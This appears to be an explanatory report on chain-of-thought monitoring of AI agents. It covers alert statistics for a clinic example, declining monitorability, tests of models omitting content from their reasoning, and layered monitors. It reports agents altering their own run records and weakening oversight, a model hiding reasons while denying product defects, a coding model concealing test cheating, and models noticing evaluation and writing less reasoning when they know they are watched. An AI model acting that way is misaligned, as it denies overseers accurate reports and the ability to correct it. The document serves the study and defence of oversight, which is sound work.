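| Messages | Number | Harmful acts | Harmful acts caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out by the fitted model | 6,000 | 60 | 48 | 59 | 45% |
| All others | 994,000 | 40 | 32 | 9,940 | 0.3% |

Staff could check every alert in the top row in about nine hours and find 48 harmful acts. If they ignored the bottom row, they would miss another 32 that the monitor had flagged. A reasonable compromise would be to investigate those alerts only when the monitor's evidence is unusually strong.

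These figures assume that the monitor's error rates are the same in the selected situations as elsewhere, which may be false. The fitted model would probably select messages from angry or threatening patients, and the agent's reasoning about those messages would mention violence and breaches of confidentiality even when the agent did nothing wrong. If this raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, only 14% of the alerts would be correct. The monitor may also be responding to the same explicit threats as the fitted model, in which case its alerts add little new evidence.

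The calculation also assumes that the fitted model is about as good a detector as the monitor, since it would have to find 60% of the harmful acts in 0.6% of the messages. The equations that have forecast language models' choices well were mostly forecasting common choices, so their success does not show that they could predict rare harmful acts this well. A weaker model might place half of the harmful acts in the riskiest tenth of the messages. The rate of harmful acts in that tenth would be 1 in 2,000, and about 4% of the alerts would be right, which is still five times as high as 0.8%.

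### How dependable the reasoning is now

All of this assumes that the reasoning contains signs a monitor can detect. That assumption is weaker in late 2026 than it was a year earlier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor and colleagues write that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

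One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. In simple dilemmas like the one about the sister, a monitor already had to rely on the agent's habit of writing out its reasoning, and the same may now be true of much harder tasks.

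In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that outside safety researchers believed Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. She pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to report such changes. According to ifeng, OpenAI has since reported that Astra's reasoning is significantly less monitorable, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged a decline in Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability.

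Some of the changes that make models harder to monitor are difficult to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) reports OpenAI's study of how different stages of development affect monitorability. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Developers want models that predict text well, so they are unlikely to give that up to keep reasoning visible. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

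### Can models control what they write?

Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the content or style of its reasoning. A model without this ability will struggle to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models mostly failed to follow such instructions in their reasoning, although they followed them easily in their final answers. These results are reassuring, but larger models had more control.

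Van Deventer and colleagues then found that the low scores are partly due to how the models begin their reasoning. They told open models, for example, to reason in Spanish, write in capitals, number each sentence or avoid a certain word. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B almost always began with "Okay", even when that broke the instruction. When the researchers kept the models from using their usual opening words, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% for Qwen and from 3% to 23% for OLMo. A model can therefore fail the test because of its first word and still have considerable control over the rest of its reasoning.

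Leaving information out is the most worrying kind of control for monitoring, and it seems to be a separate ability from adding or restyling text. Across 12 models, those that were good at adding or restyling text tended, if anything, to be worse at avoiding certain words. On a set of physics questions, skill at adding or restyling correlated positively with how easy a model was to monitor (0.29 to 0.74), while skill at avoiding words correlated negatively (−0.37 and −0.55). But the pattern varied between tests, and twelve models are too few to establish it. On Scruples, the set of ethical judgements, nearly all the models were so hard to monitor that their scores barely differed.

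AISI tested omission more directly by instructing models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. ifeng reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that they are being monitored. A catch rate measured on agents that did not know about the monitor may therefore overstate how often the monitor catches agents that do.

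Monitoring still has some use despite these trends. When Astra's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's technical report, said in May that he personally thinks AIs that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example by reading their chains of thought. He also warned that catching them may be unusually easy today.

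### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers might be able to reverse some of the decline. They could reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly or punish it when the monitor catches it doing wrong, though punishment can teach the model to hide its bad behaviour from that monitor instead of stopping. In October, Anwar and colleagues proposed a separate stage of training that uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's output beyond what the prompt already contains, and concentrates on the least informative traces. The amount of this information limits uplift, so if the training works, it should increase the advantage of reading the reasoning over even an ideal forecast from the prompt.

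They tested it on models they had deliberately made harder to monitor, using methods from earlier studies. One was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to deny product defects and disguise its reasons. After the extra training, it denied the defect in 24% of the conversations that involved one, down from 56%. A monitor caught 40% of the denials before the extra training and 93% of those that remained after it.

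The results were weaker for a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests while hiding this from a monitor. After the training, the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor had been more likely to flag honest code than cheating, and it was now nearly ten times as likely to flag cheating, but it still missed most of the cheating that remained. The training also made cheating much less frequent, so it had changed the model's behaviour as well as its reasoning.

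In a third test, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saved money but made its reasoning harder to monitor. Their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the saving. A developer may therefore be able to make reasoning cheaper with less loss of monitorability.

None of these models is close to the frontier, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that further training or attempts at evasion might undo the gains. If models can do more and more without written reasoning, developers may have to repeat the treatment for every release. The political argument for requiring this has already begun. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) insist in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

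### What several layers can add

OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence because each has gaps. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a system that reviewed the company's coding agents after each session. GPT-5.4 Thinking examined the agents' reasoning and tool use, and passed suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

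Probes read a model's activations, so they can respond to an influence that the written reasoning leaves out. A reviewer can judge whether an action makes sense in context, which a probe for a single trait cannot do. Investigators can look for evidence outside the run. At the clinic, for instance, they could check whether the address on a suspicious letter belongs to the patient's new doctor. People can then decide what to do about the agent and anyone it has affected.

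Adding a second monitor can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and checks the first monitor's 10,079 alerts. If the two make their mistakes independently, 64 correct alerts and 100 false ones remain, so 39% are right, although the system now misses 36 of the 100 harmful acts. But two language models reading the same trace will often be misled by the same sentence, and the second will then remove far fewer false alarms. Additional monitors help most when they use different evidence. A fitted model would add another kind, since it uses the agent's past behaviour instead of its activations or reasoning in the current run.

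### A benchmark for monitors

A model fitted to past choices could also serve as a benchmark that every monitor of reasoning has to beat. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this. The closest argument is from Anwar and colleagues, who point out that reasoning cannot help a monitor if it adds nothing to the prompt. OpenAI's tests have shown that monitors do better with the reasoning than with the actions and final answer alone, but that comparison doesn't use a record of past choices.

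The clinic could run such a test on last year's mail by fitting an equation to one part of the record, then applying both the equation and the monitor to the rest. Because staff can check only so many cases, the clinic should compare how many harmful acts each method finds within the same number of checks, say 200. It should also test the two together, because a monitor that finds fewer harmful acts than the equation is still worth using if the combination finds more than the equation alone.

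This benchmark would show when a monitor is mostly reacting to alarming prompts. Such a monitor might catch 80% of the harmful acts in a test, but an equation with a feature for explicit threats might catch the same ones with almost no compute. The comparison would also give early warning that the reasoning was becoming less informative. If the test cases were obvious from the prompt, the monitor might still catch 80% of them while its lead over the equation fell to zero.

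The main difficulty is finding enough harmful acts. A catch rate of 80% measured on 100 of them has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If one message in 10,000 involves such an act, the clinic would need a million messages to collect 100, and it would have to find the ones its monitor missed. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which provide more cases. But an equation fitted to simulated attacks may rely on patterns in how researchers write them. It would then set too high a standard for monitoring simulated attacks, and that standard would not apply to real ones.

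### Why the equation should not do the monitoring

The benchmark is useful only while it describes the current agent. After an update, the equation's old weights may be wrong, and nobody can tell until they compare its forecasts with the agent's new choices. More complex predictors have the same weakness. *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*, a LessWrong post, describes AISI's work on models that deliberately underperform. Probes did well at first, while a monitor reading the text did worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

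Strategic behaviour is a more serious problem, because an equation fitted to an agent's past choices is reliable only if the agent keeps choosing the same way. ifeng reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, so a record from that test may be poor evidence of how it behaves in real work. An agent waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave would have a clean record, and the equation would predict continued good behaviour. Such a plan might require long reasoning, and AISI still expects monitoring to work when the reasoning is long.

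The manager should therefore be wary of letting the equation decide which runs go unread. If the agent's harmful acts shifted to messages that the equation rates as safe, nobody would read those runs, so the change would go unrecorded. Random checks would be slow to reveal it. In the earlier example, the 994,000 messages that the fitted model did not pick out included 40 harmful acts, so a random sample of 20,000 of them would contain about one. It is safer to run the monitor on every message and use the equation only to decide which alerts staff read first.
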